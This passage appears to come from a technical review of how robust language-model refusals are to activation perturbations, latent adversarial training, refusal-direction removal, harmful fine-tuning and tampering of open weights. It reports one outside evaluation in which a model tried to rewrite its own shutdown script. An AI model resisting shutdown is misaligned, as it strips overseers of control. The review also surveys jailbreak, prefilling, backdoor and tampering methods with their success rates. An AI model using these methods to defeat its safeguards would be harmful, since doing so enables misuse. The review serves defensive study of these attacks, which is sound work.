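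They tested the idea on Pythia-1.4B, fine-tuned to classify film reviews. They attacked the model with GCG, which uses gradients to search for tokens to add to the end of each review.

| Where the training perturbations came from | GCG success after training |
|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 97% |
| The full model | 26% |
| A copy without its least important neurons | 33% |
| A copy without a random quarter of its neurons | 95% |

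The importance score multiplies a neuron's activity by its gradient, so the third row's copy keeps the neurons that most affect the loss. Perturbations from the randomly pruned copy were also optimised, with the same permitted length. Training against them achieved almost nothing, presumably because they no longer pointed in directions the full model was sensitive to. These perturbations aren't the same as random noise, and the experiment covers one small classifier on one dataset, but the result suggests that a training perturbation helps only if it comes close to making the model fail.

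He and colleagues also froze the model's weights and trained only a small correction to the activations at one layer. The correction has to cover many tokens, because attention carries a perturbation from uncorrected tokens to corrected ones. GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token and 26% when it covered the last 20. With both changes, training used 29.6% less computation than full LAT on average, but the resulting model was less robust. In Llama-3.1-8B, GCG succeeded on 15% of reviews, compared with 2% after full LAT and 97% without a defence.

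These models had trained only on perturbed activations, so the token attacks were new to them. On Qwen-2.5-3B, random tokens succeeded more often than GCG (38% against 26%). He and colleagues suggest that the random tokens exploited a bias towards one class that GCG had missed. The random attack is also a crude search, since it tries many endings for each review and needs only one to work. Still, GCG clearly failed to find some errors, so its 26% understates the model's vulnerability.

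### Training against harmful answers

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, applied targeted LAT to refusal. Each training example contains a harmful request x, a refusal c and a harmful answer r. Writing P(c) and P(r) for the probabilities that the perturbed model gives to the two answers, the inner search minimises

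−log P(r) − log(1 − P(c)),

which makes the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely. The model's weights then minimise the same expression with c and r exchanged. A further loss, which the researchers compute without any perturbation, preserves ordinary behaviour. For Llama-2 it rewards good answers to harmless requests. For Llama-3 it penalises the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which generally worked better.

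The optimiser perturbed activations at four layers spread through the network, with a separate limit on the length of the perturbation at each layer. It perturbed them only at the prompt tokens, whereas experiments like those of Korznikov and colleagues also perturb activations at the answer tokens.

The table gives success rates on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, and AutoPrompt is another token search. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance and adds GCG.

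| Test | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.086 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PAIR | 0.089 | 0.143 | 0.033 |
| Prefilling | 0.488 | 0.135 | 0.068 |
| AutoPrompt | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| GCG | 0.197 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 0.165 | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| MMLU score | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.613 |

None of these attacks was used in training, so the results test whether training on perturbed activations generalises to attacks made through text. But refusal training alone accounts for about 84% of the fall in success rates for both prefilling and GCG. Adding the perturbations halved the remaining prefilling rate and cut the remaining GCG rate by three quarters. It also lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points, a drop that refusal training alone did not cause.

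Some of that extra robustness may come from the embedding perturbations that the last column combines with LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested embedding perturbations without LAT on Llama-2-7B-chat. These lowered prefilling from 0.277 to 0.043 and GCG from 0.168 to 0.019, so also perturbing deeper layers could add little robustness to these attacks.

The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the answers their judge flagged were false alarms. A second judge flagged even more answers, with rates of 0.729 for prefilling and 0.596 for GCG on the original Llama-3 model, but the comparisons between training methods were much the same. The researchers could still jailbreak the trained model by hand, for example with a question framed as history homework.

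An untargeted version, which optimised perturbations only to prevent a refusal, did about as well as the targeted version or slightly worse against most attacks, and far worse against prefilling and GCG. But it did less damage to general performance.

LAT also takes much less computation than training against optimised prompts. R2D2, the leading method of that kind, keeps generating new GCG prompts as the model trains. It used 6,558 times as many passes through the model as refusal training, while the version of LAT with embedding and latent perturbations used 9 times as many. The difference in GPU hours was smaller, about 36-fold, probably because most of R2D2's extra passes only run the model forwards, which is faster than computing gradients. On Llama-2, that version of LAT did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure.

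### Backdoors and unlearning

Targeted LAT was very effective at removing backdoors (also called trojans). Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that answer harmful requests whenever the prompt contains a secret phrase, and trained them to prefer harmless answers, with and without LAT. They scored the responses with a reward model that gives safer answers higher scores. In one model, responses to prompts containing the phrase scored −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 with LAT. Before training, the same model scored 2.2 when the phrase was absent, so LAT had essentially disabled the backdoor. LAT succeeded in all five models and didn't require knowing the phrase.

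Differences between the trojans may explain why this result differs from the runs in which Casper and colleagues strengthened a trojan. The trojans in those earlier text-generation experiments produced a meaningless string, and nothing directed the untargeted optimiser towards the activations that lead to it. The backdoors in the later experiments made the model comply with harmful requests, the same behaviour that the targeted optimiser was designed to cause, so LAT could train against the behaviour without finding its trigger. A backdoor with an unexpected effect, such as inserting a subtle bug into code, would be a harder test.

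Sheshadri and colleagues also used LAT to help models unlearn dangerous knowledge. Zephyr-7B answered 62.5% of multiple-choice biology questions correctly. A standard unlearning method reduced this to 37.4%, and adding LAT reduced it to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But the models had not lost the knowledge entirely, since across methods and subjects, repeated training on just two examples recovered 60% of the lost performance with LAT and 75% without it.

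### Circuit breakers and steering defences

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, change a model's activations on harmful text without searching for perturbations. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, give the training loss as

c₁·max(0, cos(h(x), h′(x))) + c₂·‖h(z) − h′(z)‖.

Here h is the original model's activation and h′ is the new model's, x is harmful text, and z is ordinary text. The first term pushes the activations for harmful text at least 90° away from the original ones, so the model can't continue the text normally. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text close to the original ones. During training, c₁ falls and c₂ rises.

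Neither term in the circuit breaker loss includes a perturbation, so any protection it gives against changes to activations is a by-product. Measuring that protection requires attacking the activations.

Assogba and colleagues trained their own LAT and circuit-breaker versions of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and compared them with several defences that change activations while the model runs. One of these defences, their own method CC-Delta, uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that change when a harmful request appears inside a jailbreak prompt, then adds a fixed steering vector that reverses those changes.

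LAT reached the highest safety scores on three of the four models. On Llama-3.1-8B, CC-Delta was about as safe and kept considerably more of the model's usefulness. Developers can also adjust CC-Delta's strength after training, but not LAT's. The two training-based defences used about twice as much data, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

Circuit breakers did worst overall because the fluency of the answers fell almost to zero on three models. But Assogba and colleagues measured fluency on answers to harmful requests, the kind of answer circuit breakers are designed to disrupt, so the low scores aren't evidence that ordinary conversation suffered. The low fluency scores do reduce the method's usefulness score, which averages fluency with scores on MMLU and an instruction-following test. The researchers also trained for longer than the original recipe specified, so another implementation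 might behave differently.

All thirteen attacks in this comparison were jailbreak prompts, so a high safety score is evidence that a model resists such prompts, but only weak evidence that it resists attackers who can edit its activations.

### Training without the refusal direction

Yu and colleagues replaced LAT's gradient search with the removal of the refusal direction. Their method, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), uses 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests to recompute each layer's refusal direction every four training steps. It removes these directions from the activations of some harmful requests and trains the model to refuse those requests anyway. It leaves the activations of harmless requests unchanged. Without the updates, the model could learn to represent refusal along a new direction that the training never removes.

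For each ordinary training step, ReFAT takes 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, while LAT takes 11 of each.

Yu and colleagues compared it with other methods on Llama-3-8B. For LAT, they used the model Sheshadri and colleagues released. The figures are success rates, averaged over three judges.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction removed | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 65.9 |
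| Refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 65.0 |
| R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 64.4 |
| Embedding perturbations | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 65.0 |
| LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 63.8 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 65.2 |

ReFAT more than halved the success of GCG and PAIR, although it had not trained on these text attacks. Its striking result, a fall in attack success from 53.3% to 10.4%, was against removal, the perturbation it did train on. The other methods had not trained on removal, which still succeeded more than a third of the time against each of them. LAT was the best defence against GCG but protected less against removal than perturbing the embeddings did.

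ReFAT removes only the difference of means, so a harder test would be to search the trained model by gradient for other directions that control refusal, as Wollschläger and colleagues did in ordinary models. The GCG attacks that still worked also suggest gaps in its coverage, because they often made the model answer in another language or in very informal English, unlike the instructions Yu and colleagues used to compute the directions.

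The table is also an independent check on LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues found that GCG succeeded 95% less often against the released model than against the original, and PAIR 63% less often. Yu and colleagues found reductions of 67% and 31%. The two evaluations used different requests and judges, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the protection was clearly weaker in the second.

The two papers' results differ even more for refusal training. It reduced GCG's success by 80% in Sheshadri and colleagues' paper but did not reduce it in the other. Sheshadri and colleagues' version also trains the model away from harmful answers, which may be why it worked better.

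### Training with noise

Gu and colleagues trained models with random noise added to their activations, using a method called layer-wise adversarial patch training (LAPT). Despite its name, the method does not search for adversarial perturbations. They first collected 4,862 cases in which noise at some layer had turned a safe answer into an unsafe one. For 60% of these cases, they added the same kind of noise at the vulnerable layer and trained the model to give its original, safe answer. After 20 training steps, they averaged the new weights with the old ones, using the largest proportion of new weights that did not lower a common-sense test score by more than five points.

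They tested the result on the other 40% of cases. The mean success rate of noise across the most vulnerable layer and its neighbours fell from 57% to 22% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 29% to 9% in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. It fell only from 35% to 28% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the new weights made up a tenth of the weight average, compared with half in the other two models.

These results are evidence that training can reduce failures under one kind of noise, but the evidence has some weaknesses. All the cases come from the same 100 requests, so unless the split kept requests apart, a model may have been trained on a request at one layer and tested on it at another. Gu and colleagues also didn't include a model trained on the same safe answers without noise, so extra refusal training could account for some of the improvement. Even with no perturbation, the trained Qwen model's rate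 of harmful answers on a separate set of requests fell from 63% to 16%.

The paper reports no test of the trained models against its own gradient attack. The attack's perturbation is as long as the noise, but under the flat-boundary model, tolerating the noise requires a margin of only about 5% of that length. There is therefore little reason to expect LAPT to stop the attack.

### A trained model's own refusal direction

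Anyone who can edit a model's activations can usually also read them and estimate a refusal direction from the trained model itself. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared directions estimated this way with directions borrowed from other models. They used three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained with embedding perturbations, and one trained with untargeted LAT at layer 4, using the code from Casper and colleagues. They removed each direction at every layer and token and counted refusals on 520 harmful requests.

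| Model under attack | Its own direction | The original model's direction | The LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding perturbations | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

When Abbas and colleagues removed the original model's direction, the LAT model refused slightly more often than the others. When they removed each model's own direction, it refused least often. They conclude that LAT makes a model more robust to the removal of another model's direction but more vulnerable to the removal of its own. The evidence that the LAT model is more vulnerable than the original is weak, because their refusal rates differed by only 3.5 points, which is well within sampling error. The 21-point difference from the embedding-trained model exceeds sampling error.

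That large difference mostly reflects how well each direction works as an attack. The LAT model's direction was the most damaging for all three models, and it cut the embedding-trained model's refusals from 38.1% to 13.7%. If an attacker can choose any of the three directions, the LAT model comes out most robust, refusing 16.9% of the time, compared with 13.7% for the embedding-trained model and 10.8% for the original. Its lead over the original is about three standard errors, but its lead over the embedding-trained model could be chance.

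A model can look robust only because the refusal direction estimated from it is inaccurate. An attacker could train a copy of an open model with LAT and use the copy to find a better direction for attacking the original. Surviving the removal of one estimated direction is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

Abbas and colleagues suggest that LAT makes refusal easier to capture in a single vector. They took the differences between activations for pairs of harmful and harmless requests. The two main directions accounted for 74% of the variance in these differences in the LAT model, compared with 54% in the original. They had expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions. The study compared three versions of one model, so the link between this concentration and the stronger attack is plausible but not established.

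LAT's advantage is small in absolute terms. Under the best of the three directions, the LAT model failed to refuse 83% of requests. Abbas and colleagues counted refusals, not harmful content, so some of those answers may have been harmless. The result is still consistent with the 45% success rate Yu and colleagues found for a different LAT model.

One likely reason is that removing a direction differs from the perturbations used in training. LAT optimises perturbations at a few chosen layers and within a norm limit, so later layers can rebuild the refusal signal. Removal at every layer prevents this along the chosen direction. Training with removal, as in ReFAT, closes this gap, but an attacker can choose a different kind of perturbation. Measuring how much margin LAT adds would require running a strong gradient search on the same model before and after training, and comparing the smallest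 relative norms at which the search breaks refusal.

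## Open-weight models: attackers who control the whole computation

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can compute any gradient, add vectors of any length at any layer, and retrain the model and save the result. A model that refused under every activation perturbation up to some length would block only one of these attacks. That attack is probably not the most damaging one, because fine-tuning (training a model further on chosen examples) has generally beaten activation perturbations when researchers compared the two.

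### What the weights add

The only real limit on the length of a perturbation is that very long ones turn the output into gibberish, which is useless to an attacker. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore count an attack as successful only if harmful compliance rises while the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, falls by no more than a tenth. When they dropped the MMLU-Pro condition and searched only for the most harmful-looking answers, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%.

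Changing a model's weights also perturbs its activations. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and the attacker changes W to W + ΔW, the layer's output shifts by ΔW·x. Unlike a steering vector, which is the same for every input, this shift depends on x, so it can be large for harmful requests and close to zero for everything else. Fine-tuning uses gradients to find such changes in all layers together, and we can infer almost nothing about these changes from a guarantee for one layer's activations.

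Weight edits are also permanent. Once the attacker has saved the edited model, anyone who downloads a copy gets a model that rarely refuses.

Finally, nobody can watch or limit the attacker's attempts. A method that works once in a thousand tries has a 95% chance of working at least once in 3,000, and the attacker can keep whichever version does best, so the low average failure rates of random perturbations are not very reassuring here. All of this applies equally to stolen weights.

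### The safety basin

Random changes to a model's weights leave refusal intact up to a point, much as random changes to its activations do. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, took four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and moved all the weights θ in a random direction d:

θ(α) = θ + α·d.

They scaled d to match the norm of each layer's weights, so α measures the size of the perturbation relative to the weights. They counted how many of 80 harmful requests each model answered. The count stayed close to its original low level as α grew, then rose almost as a step function. They call the flat region the safety basin. All four models had one, though its width and depth varied.

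Peng and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, so gibberish would count too. They report fluent text at points where the rate of harmful answers was high, but they also found that models broke down completely once α passed one half. Some of the answers counted as harmful at large α may therefore be incoherent.

They also concluded that the basin shape is specific to safety, because scores on knowledge questions declined gradually from the original weights. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, however, also found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge when it marked written answers right or wrong, but smooth curves when it scored probabilities. Right-or-wrong scoring probably accounts for part of the flatness, since probabilities can shift a lot before an answer changes. It may not account for all of it, because the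 models often reworded their answers inside the basin and still got them right.

Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples quickly takes a model out of the basin. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, Llama-2-7B-chat answered 85.2% of 520 harmful requests after training on ten such examples, up from 0.2%, and Vicuna-7B answered 89.2%, up from 2.5%. Models trained on 100 harmful and 100 safe examples together stayed in the basin and kept refusing. Adding safe examples helps a company that fine-tunes models for customers, but an attacker would leave them out.

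Peng and colleagues had to use the direction from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones to plot the path that fine-tuning took, because a random direction is nearly at right angles to that path. The same √d argument applies to weights. With 7 billion of them, √d is about 84,000, so the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 0.00001. *AsFT* (2025) includes random directions in its formal definition of the safety basin, so a model can have a wide basin by that definition and still fail after a tiny step in a direction that nobody sampled.

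*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape* compared weight changes of the same length in random and worst-case directions. For Qwen2.5-7B, it found with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left the safety score unchanged when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight. Along directions found by gradient search, every ability it tested had collapsed by the smallest step plotted, so the data give only an upper limit on the distance at which collapse begins.

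Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples gave a more selective direction than the worst-case one. Safety collapsed quickly along it, while mathematics and coding abilities survived. An attacker would much prefer this direction, because the worst-case one ruins the whole model.

The same paper applies randomised smoothing to the weights. In its example, a model with noise of standard deviation 0.003 on every weight scores at least 0.9 on a safety test. The guaranteed score falls to one half once fine-tuning has moved the weights a distance of 0.0038. For a model with 7 billion weights, the noise vector has a length of about 250. A fine-tuning step that changed each of those weights by 0.00001 would move the model a distance of 0.84, more than 200 times the distance at which the guaranteed score reaches one half.

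Random weight changes are a more useful test for changes that aren't meant to affect safety. In the paper, a small GPT-2 model trained with noise on its weights lost less of its earlier ability during later, ordinary fine-tuning. The evidence is much weaker for malicious fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues propose the average depth of the basin as a measure of how risky a model is to fine-tune. Llama-2 scored 85 and Vicuna 73, which ranks them correctly, but fine-tuning on ten harmful examples broke refusal in both.

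### Tampering as a conservative test

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks through text with attacks on a model's internals. The researchers used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology and saved eight versions from each training run. With one publicly released model, this gave 65 models. They ran five input attacks, which search for prompts, and six tampering attacks. Two of the tampering attacks optimised perturbations of the embeddings or of deeper activations, one pruned the weights that seemed least important, and three fine-tuned the model, one of them on harmless text.

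The table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. TAR, short for tamper attack resistance, trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. RMU misdirects a model's activations on hazardous text.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% |
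| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Fine-tuning restored most of the circuit-breaker model's knowledge within 16 steps, although someone who tested the model only with prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points. TAR resisted fine-tuning best, but its model could barely write fluent text.

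Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering predicts how well a model will withstand input attacks that its developers haven't seen. The better of the two harmful fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as secret attacks from the UK government's AI Security Institute on 60. Fine-tuning therefore usually gave a conservative estimate, one that overstated the danger from prompts.

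The success of activation attacks correlated with the success of input attacks, so activation attacks helped to show which models were weaker. The effects of pruning and harmless fine-tuning also correlated with the success of input attacks, although neither method is designed to cause failures. Random noise might therefore also help to rank models, though Che and colleagues didn't test it.

A conservative estimate requires much more than a ranking does, because the test must be at least as strong as the attacks it stands in for, and random noise is weaker. Korznikov and colleagues' random vectors broke 4.6% of Llama3.1-8B's refusals, while the best text attack in Yu and colleagues' experiments succeeded on 29.9% of requests to the closely related Llama-3-8B. The two studies used different requests and judges, but noise of that strength would clearly be a poor upper estimate of what prompts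 can do.

Even for fine-tuning, the conservative estimate is an observed pattern that has not been proved. All 65 models descend from one original, and many are snapshots of the same training run, so they are far from 65 independent cases. Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine models fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat input attacks, but the sample was too small to establish a correlation between tampering and input attacks.

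### How widely edited models circulate

Removing refusal from open models is now routine. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted models published on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 original models from which someone had deliberately removed the safety behaviour, and 8,164 compressed copies that are easier to run on ordinary computers. Three accounts had published 52% of the copies. Removing an original from the site does little to limit access, because copies remain under other accounts and on other sites.

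In late 2025 a free tool automated the removal of refusal directions, which had previously required some knowledge of how transformers work. The average number of original models produced this way rose from about 89 a month to about 338, and by early 2026 the tool accounted for 54% of new ones. Most people who want a model that doesn't refuse don't need to search for a perturbation themselves.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used a different method and found 11,598 uncensored models, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. One had over 2.5 million, so a typical model may have far fewer than the average, and download counts don't measure the number of users. 10a Labs also looked for software built on such models and found 1,643 public projects on GitHub. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

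These counts are approximate. An AI classifier sorted 10a Labs' candidates, and nobody checked its accuracy against human labels. The company also counted repositories, some of which may contain the same weights. The edits don't always work completely, and an earlier survey that 10a Labs cites found that uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

### Training models to resist tampering

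TAR, introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), is the best-known attempt to make a model's refusal or ignorance survive fine-tuning. During training, it simulates attacks and adjusts the starting weights after each one so that the attack achieves less. This is adversarial training with weight changes in place of activation perturbations. According to the paper, TAR was the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks in its own evaluation.

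Later tests were less favourable. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, tuning the attack settings for each model. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack while keeping most of its ability. The 21 included versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with LAT, circuit breakers and ReFAT. Training a version with TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but that version's MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 18% even before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

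Their one attack on internal representations, which perturbed embeddings, had a fairly mild effect on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning had a much stronger effect. Even fine-tuning on harmless data raised harmfulness, so a user can weaken a model's refusals by accident. Smaller trials on two models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave no sign that size protects against fine-tuning.

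Some defences against harmful fine-tuning can be bypassed without fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two of them, TAR and SEAM. SEAM is designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability. Both defences assume that an attacker has to teach the model something harmful. But an ordinary model already contains a lot of information that it refuses to give, so the attacker may only need to switch off the refusal. Removing the refusal direction, or writing the first words of the answer, raised the attack success rate from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

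The upper figures come from trying many versions of the edit and counting a request as broken if any version worked. This is a reasonable measure for an attacker with unlimited private attempts, but it overstates how many requests any single edited model would break on. The results for TAR are also uncertain, because the paper reports both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same search on the same test set. When Kuo and colleagues also removed the refusal direction during training, much as ReFAT does, attack success fell by 10% to 20%.

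### Leaving the knowledge out

A perturbation can make a model use what it learned in training, but it can't supply facts that neither the model nor the attacker has. Fort's perturbations could make a model output almost any short text, but the attacker needed to have the text already. Filtering the training data relies on this limit, because removing a model's refusals reveals much less if it never learned how to do something dangerous.

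O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents about hazardous biology from the training data. Their strictest filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the main training set. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models with defences added after training. Che and colleagues had undone unlearning in the same subject within 16 steps.

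Actively suppressing a subject during training may help further. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered data with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To bring a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

Filtering fails if the attacker can put the missing information in the prompt, for example by connecting the model to a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breakers helped against this, but none of their defences withstood fine-tuning combined with documents supplied in the prompt. Filtering also can't do much about requests that need no specialised knowledge, such as writing a fraudulent email, because a model that can write a polite business email already has most of what it needs.

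The evidence from models of biological sequences is more discouraging. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that a linear probe on Evo 2's activations could still predict virulence and the effects of mutations, without fine-tuning. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, so the filter's effect is hard to judge.

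### How developers assess a release

If anyone can remove a model's refusals, a release assessment should measure what the model can do without them. Developers have been slow to do this. According to Che and colleagues, Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 included no tampering attacks. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found little public evidence that leading open-model developers thoroughly tested their models with safeguards removed.

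Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to try to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace et al., 2026, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk threshold. Compared with other open models, it might have added slightly to biological capability. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the method but did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

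A worst-case fine-tuning test gives only a lower bound on what others could get out of the model, since someone with better data or more time may get more. It is still much more informative than testing a model that refuses. The UK AI Security Institute also favours audits with full access to open models, arguing that prompting alone can't assess the risks of modification.

More developers now publish such assessments. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests, external tests by four organisations and a fine-tuning study for its Inkling models. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December 2026 that sorts its unreleased models into three risk tiers. The tiers depend on how a model compares with the strongest open model and with leading closed models in four areas of risk. If a model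 matches leading closed models in any area, DeepSeek can release its weights only if it documents a safety margin below critical thresholds, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

DeepSeek will also test every model intended for open release without the filters that surround its hosted service. In an outside evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them. But removing the filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so testers will underestimate what an attacker can do unless they also fine-tune the model or edit out its refusals.

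Public rules have more gaps. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model's weights. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the voluntary US federal review of new frontier models exempts open-weight models from American companies.

### Marginal risk

An open model without refusals adds risk only if it helps someone do harm they couldn't do as easily by other means. In 10a Labs' count, 41% of the entries were models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, many of which may offer little beyond what a search engine or another open model provides. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends measuring this marginal risk by comparing each new model with existing tools, but notes that most evaluations still don't do so systematically.

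On this view, a very weak model could be safe to release even if its refusals fail at the first attempt, and a very capable one could be unsafe even if its refusals survive a good deal of tampering. This seems right, and it makes the robustness of refusals secondary for open releases. Openness also has benefits to weigh against the risk. For example, DeepSeek argues that cybersecurity defenders can run open models on their own systems.

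But marginal risk can look small at every release and still add up. If each new open model is 5% more capable than the best existing one, ten releases raise capability by 63%. And no one can recall the earlier models if their risks turn out to be worse than expected.

A small margin also does not show how high the absolute risk is. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Other open models did about as well, so the release added little to what was already available. But the best models were within five points of the estimated score of human experts.

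The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities (cited in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). If that gap persists, cyber capabilities that companies now offer only through monitored services will be available within a year in models whose refusals anyone can remove.

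## Hosted models: which internal perturbations outsiders and accidents can cause

Most people use a language model through a company's servers. They can send it text, and often images, but they can't read or edit its activations. Their input still helps determine the activations, as do the operator's settings and the hardware. A harmful vector threatens a hosted model only if the input, settings, or hardware can produce it or another activation with the same effect.

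### What text can reach

A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so there are finitely many prompts up to a given length. The activations they produce at a given layer are separate points in a continuous space. If someone adds a vector to one of these points, the result will almost never be one of the others.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves this for random vectors and for difference-of-means steering vectors. Someone could choose a vector that turns one prompt's activation into another's at a single token, but the activations at the next token would differ. The proof builds on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), according to which two different prompts can produce the same activation only if the model's weights fall in a set with probability zero.

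Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Their search tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one that reproduces the activation, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it found no matching first token for any model or prompt. When they instead took the closest match at each position, they mostly got the original request back, and the model refused it as usual.

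This search covers only prompts of the same length as the original, and a steered activation unsurprisingly stays closer to its starting point than to any other token's activation. The theorem rules out only exact matches, and Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to later work. Counting prompts can't rule out near matches either. An activation with 4,096 entries of 16 bits has at most 2^65,536 possible values, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more prompts than that once they are about 3,900 tokens long. Long prompts could therefore come close to a great many vectors, unless their activations all lie in a small part of the space.

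An attacker doesn't need to reproduce a particular steering vector with text. In the flat-boundary model, refusal fails everywhere beyond the boundary, so a text attack succeeds if it moves the activations to any point there, not only the one a steering vector reaches. Jailbreak prompts evidently do this, often by reducing activation along the model's refusal direction.

Mishra and colleagues placed up to 64 examples of compliance before a harmful request to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. With 32 or more examples, the model often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones than they were with no examples. They conclude that adding examples and steering work by different means. That may be right, but distance is a poor test because the added text also changes thousands of dimensions unrelated to refusal, so two activations could have the same component along the refusal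 direction and still be far apart.

Their comparison of success rates on 572 harmful requests is more informative. The text attack makes the answer begin with "Here". It raised the rate at which Llama-3-8B-Instruct failed to refuse from 3.8% to 92.8%, and steering raised it to 99.0%. For a version trained with LAT, the rates were 0% with the text attack and 91.0% with steering. These rates come from a search for refusal phrases, so some of the answers may have been harmless. The text attack requires a service that lets users write the start of the model's answer.

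Steering almost always worked on the LAT model and this text attack never did, so we can't infer a text vulnerability from an activation attack. But in Yu and colleagues' tests, requests reworded by another language model still got past a LAT version of Llama-3-8B about a fifth of the time. Text may therefore still be able to break refusal even if no prompt reproduces a given steering vector.

### Images, embeddings and retrieved vectors

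Many models that accept images convert each one into a few hundred vectors and insert these among the token embeddings. Pixel values are nearly continuous, so an attacker with the weights can compute gradients with respect to the pixels and run projected gradient descent on the image, which is easier than searching over discrete tokens. The same attack works in principle on audio, since the values in a recording are also nearly continuous.

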